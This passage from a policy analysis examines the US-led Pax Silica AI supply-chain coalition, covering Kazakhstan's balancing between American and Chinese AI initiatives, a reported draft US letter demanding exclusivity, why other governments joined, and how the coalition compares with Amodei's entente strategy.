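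Kazakhstan needs technology from both the United States and China. In RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, Assel Bitabar reports that both of the country's national supercomputers use Nvidia H200 chips, and that the first was late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export license. A planned $10 billion data center complex in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz would have 100,000 American chips. Two of Kazakhstan's Kazakh-language models are built on weights that Meta published, while a third, AlemLLM, came from a partnership with the Chinese company 01.AI. China is also a neighbor and one of Kazakhstan's main trading partners.

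Kazakhstan can offer uranium in return. It mined about 40 percent of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, second only to Canada, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). Those reactors generate some of the electricity that American data centers use.

On August 14 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling the 35 signatories of the June statement to pick a side. The American group would exclude countries that also joined a competing one (*US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race*, 2026). The draft never mentions China. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the draft's warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and its description of the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment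 and "not merely a membership subscription". The State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents".

Washington had still not sent the letter by November 9, according to *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026), an opinion piece in The Astana Times. The wording could still change. No government had officially received the letter, and none seems to have replied in public. Kazakhstan made no public comment and kept working with both sides. It offers to help Washington promote voluntary safety rules that six American AI companies signed at the White House in September. It gives Beijing a respected founding member for WAICO, and Tokayev has offered to host the organization's first meeting.

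Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist whom Haidar interviewed, thinks his country is unlikely to give up AI cooperation with China. He thinks much depends on whether Washington makes technological alignment a condition of the wider partnership. That would be a far stronger threat than the one in the draft, because losing export licenses could stop the Ekibastuz project, while losing a seat in Pax Silica would do Kazakhstan little harm as long as the initiative has so few results.

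An exclusive condition is also harder on a recipient than most other conditions are. If Kazakhstan left WAICO and cooled its relations with Beijing, it would have a weaker alternative when Washington next changed its terms. In the acceptance test, the condition increases both what the recipient gives up by signing and what it loses if access ends. Kazakhstan could reasonably ask for something in return, such as guaranteed licenses for the 100,000 chips.

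The condition would also be difficult to apply fairly. The June statement does not forbid signatories from joining other organizations, so Washington would be adding a term after they had signed. China also plans to offer its application centers through groups to which many Pax Silica members already belong. Singapore and the Philippines are in ASEAN, Qatar and the UAE are in the Arab League, and India and Kazakhstan are in the Shanghai Cooperation Organization. Argentina and Costa Rica belong to the Latin American group on Xi's list. All eight could receive Chinese help without joining WAICO, and Washington would have to decide whether that counts as choosing China.

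The draft reflects a reasonable concern that a member with close ties to Beijing might pass on any information Pax Silica members share about chip shipments or weaknesses in their supply chains. The Times of Central Asia suggests examining what Kazakhstan has agreed to do through WAICO and whether any of it affects particular Pax Silica projects. That would let the United States keep sensitive work away from a member without expelling it.

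### Why other governments signed

The European Union gave mostly economic reasons when it signed the Pax Silica declaration on June 25. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) said that the initiative would strengthen silicon supply chains and create opportunities for European business, and that cooperation would contribute to the EU's "tech sovereignty". Shortly before signing, the Commission had adopted measures to build up Europe's own technology, including a second Chips Act. The EU seems to treat Pax Silica as one source of security among several.

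Finland, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Sweden also joined separately. The Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, argues that Europe's lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy weakens its bargaining power, and that the United States considers a fragmented Europe easier to manage. If the Dutch government bargains alone over ASML's lithography machines, Europe's strongest asset, the rest of Europe benefits little from them.

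Japan explains its participation in Pax Silica in terms of supply chains, not access to American models. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) stresses economic security and cooperation among "like-minded countries". Japan and South Korea both make things that American AI companies need, so they join partly as suppliers, which gives them a better fallback than countries that join only as customers.

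India seems to have been more worried about being left out. It did not sign or take part in December, and some commentators feared it had missed a chance to shape the project. It signed two months later, on the last day of the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi. Bhandari (2026), at the Carnegie Endowment, writes that India's accession was no surprise but came sooner than expected. Joining early makes sense if members will write the rules, as the San Francisco working groups may do. India is now in that smaller group, unlike most of the countries that joined after it.

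The Gulf states' deals show their reasons more clearly than their statements do. The UAE had already obtained license-free chips when it signed in San Francisco, and Qatar was about to get permission to buy its own. Both can bargain as investors as well as customers because they have money that Pax Silica needs. The planned investors in its fund include Mubadala, an Emirati state investment company, along with Japan's SoftBank and Singapore's Temasek.

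Poorer countries have less to bargain with. The National names no African members of Pax Silica, while WAICO's founders include African countries. Fortune (2026) quotes a conference participant who took Xi's speech as a signal that China can be a reliable partner to the developing world. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund to pay for infrastructure, skills and companies. So far, however, neither power has offered them help on anything like that scale. The proposed fund is 240 times the size of the planned Pax Silica Fund, and China's training places would not provide data centers.

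### Surveys and votes

In a spring 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 37 percent of people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27 percent trusted China, compared with 53 percent for the European Union. The survey asked about regulation, not offers to share AI, but a government that ties itself closely to the United States or China may have to defend the choice to a skeptical public.

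Southeast Asian elites are almost evenly divided between the United States and China. Each year the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks officials, academics, businesspeople and others in the region which side ASEAN should choose if it had to. In 2024, 50.5 percent chose China. In 2025, 52.3 percent chose the United States. The question covers relations as a whole, not just AI, and both surveys came before Pax Silica. Still, if a letter required these governments to choose, the people who advise them would split almost in half.

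Votes at the United Nations show that countries can work with the United States on chips without supporting its position on AI governance. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, both without a vote. In February 2026 it approved the members of a new UN scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and many American allies voted in favor. If the United States wanted political support in return for sharing AI, it had not received that support by then, even from close partners.

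### Who depends on whom

Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists the main criticisms of the initiative: it is non-binding, unfocused, centered on the United States, and inconsistent in leaving out important countries such as Canada and Mexico. Other critics of American AI deals, such as Caffarra, fear deeper dependence on American companies. Pax Silica can be non-binding and still make its members dependent, because switching costs make it hard for a country to change suppliers even when no agreement prevents it.

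Bean, who works at the think tank ORF America, nevertheless considers Pax Silica the best-placed group of its kind. No country can build the whole supply chain alone, and the United States needs its partners' minerals, factories, skilled workers and investment. The group's loose structure lets Washington tailor each agreement to the partner's strengths. Bean warns that the approach will fail if partners do not see clear benefits, and finds few tangible results so far.

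Dependence is mutual for some members. American companies would struggle to replace Dutch lithography machines or Korean memory, and reactor operators would struggle to replace Kazakh uranium quickly. The Philippines supplies mainly land and labor, which Washington could find elsewhere. Talvera, with no scarce input, would be in a similar position.

The loose structure also gives the United States an advantage in bargaining. Washington negotiates with each partner separately, and the partners have no common position on what happens if it cuts off one of them. When Singapore faced new chip licenses the day after signing, no other member seems to have objected publicly. A clause committing members to consult before restricting one another's supplies would somewhat limit the United States' freedom but give partners a reason to believe that membership protects them.

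The evidence from Pax Silica's first year supports the critics' view that it is not binding, but doesn't yet show whether Bean's hopes for it are justified. He proposed judging it by whether it had produced investments, mineral purchase agreements, construction or money from Congress by its first anniversary in December 2026. The San Francisco Declaration added working groups, which don't meet any of these criteria.

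### How far Pax Silica resembles the entente strategy

Pax Silica shares the entente strategy's starting point. The United States gathers allies around the AI supply chain, tries to keep sensitive technology from its adversaries, and draws in more countries by offering them a share of the gains. Pax Silica grew from seven members to 25 in under a year, much like the steadily widening coalition Amodei describes. The draft letter fits his expectation that holdouts will become isolated.

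Unlike the coalition Amodei described, Pax Silica includes the UAE, Qatar and Kazakhstan, which are not democracies. None of its documents contains a request that these countries become more democratic or support democracy elsewhere. Countries seem to qualify through their capital, minerals, factories or location. This makes the offer easier for autocratic governments to accept, but it also means the coalition could succeed without strengthening democracy, which was Amodei's reason for proposing a coalition.

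Pax Silica also doesn't call for anyone to give up frontier AI. The June statement encourages signatories to advance innovation in both open and closed AI models. Japan, India or the EU could build a competitor to the best American models without violating any of these texts. Aschenbrenner's proposal would have required most recipients to forgo superintelligence projects, and O'Keefe's would have imposed safety rules. The Pax Silica texts do neither, so they would do little to slow a race or make it safer.

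Pax Silica also offers smaller benefits. Amodei imagined sharing the medicines and economic growth that powerful AI would bring, whereas Pax Silica members get a chance to invest in the industry that builds it. Pax Silica includes no final bargain for China, and the United States has not published what China would have to do to join. Chinese state media responded to the San Francisco Declaration by calling the signatories an exclusive small circle that was politicizing and blockading the supply chain (Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026)). Washington could answer that China is free to build its own coalition and has begun to do so.
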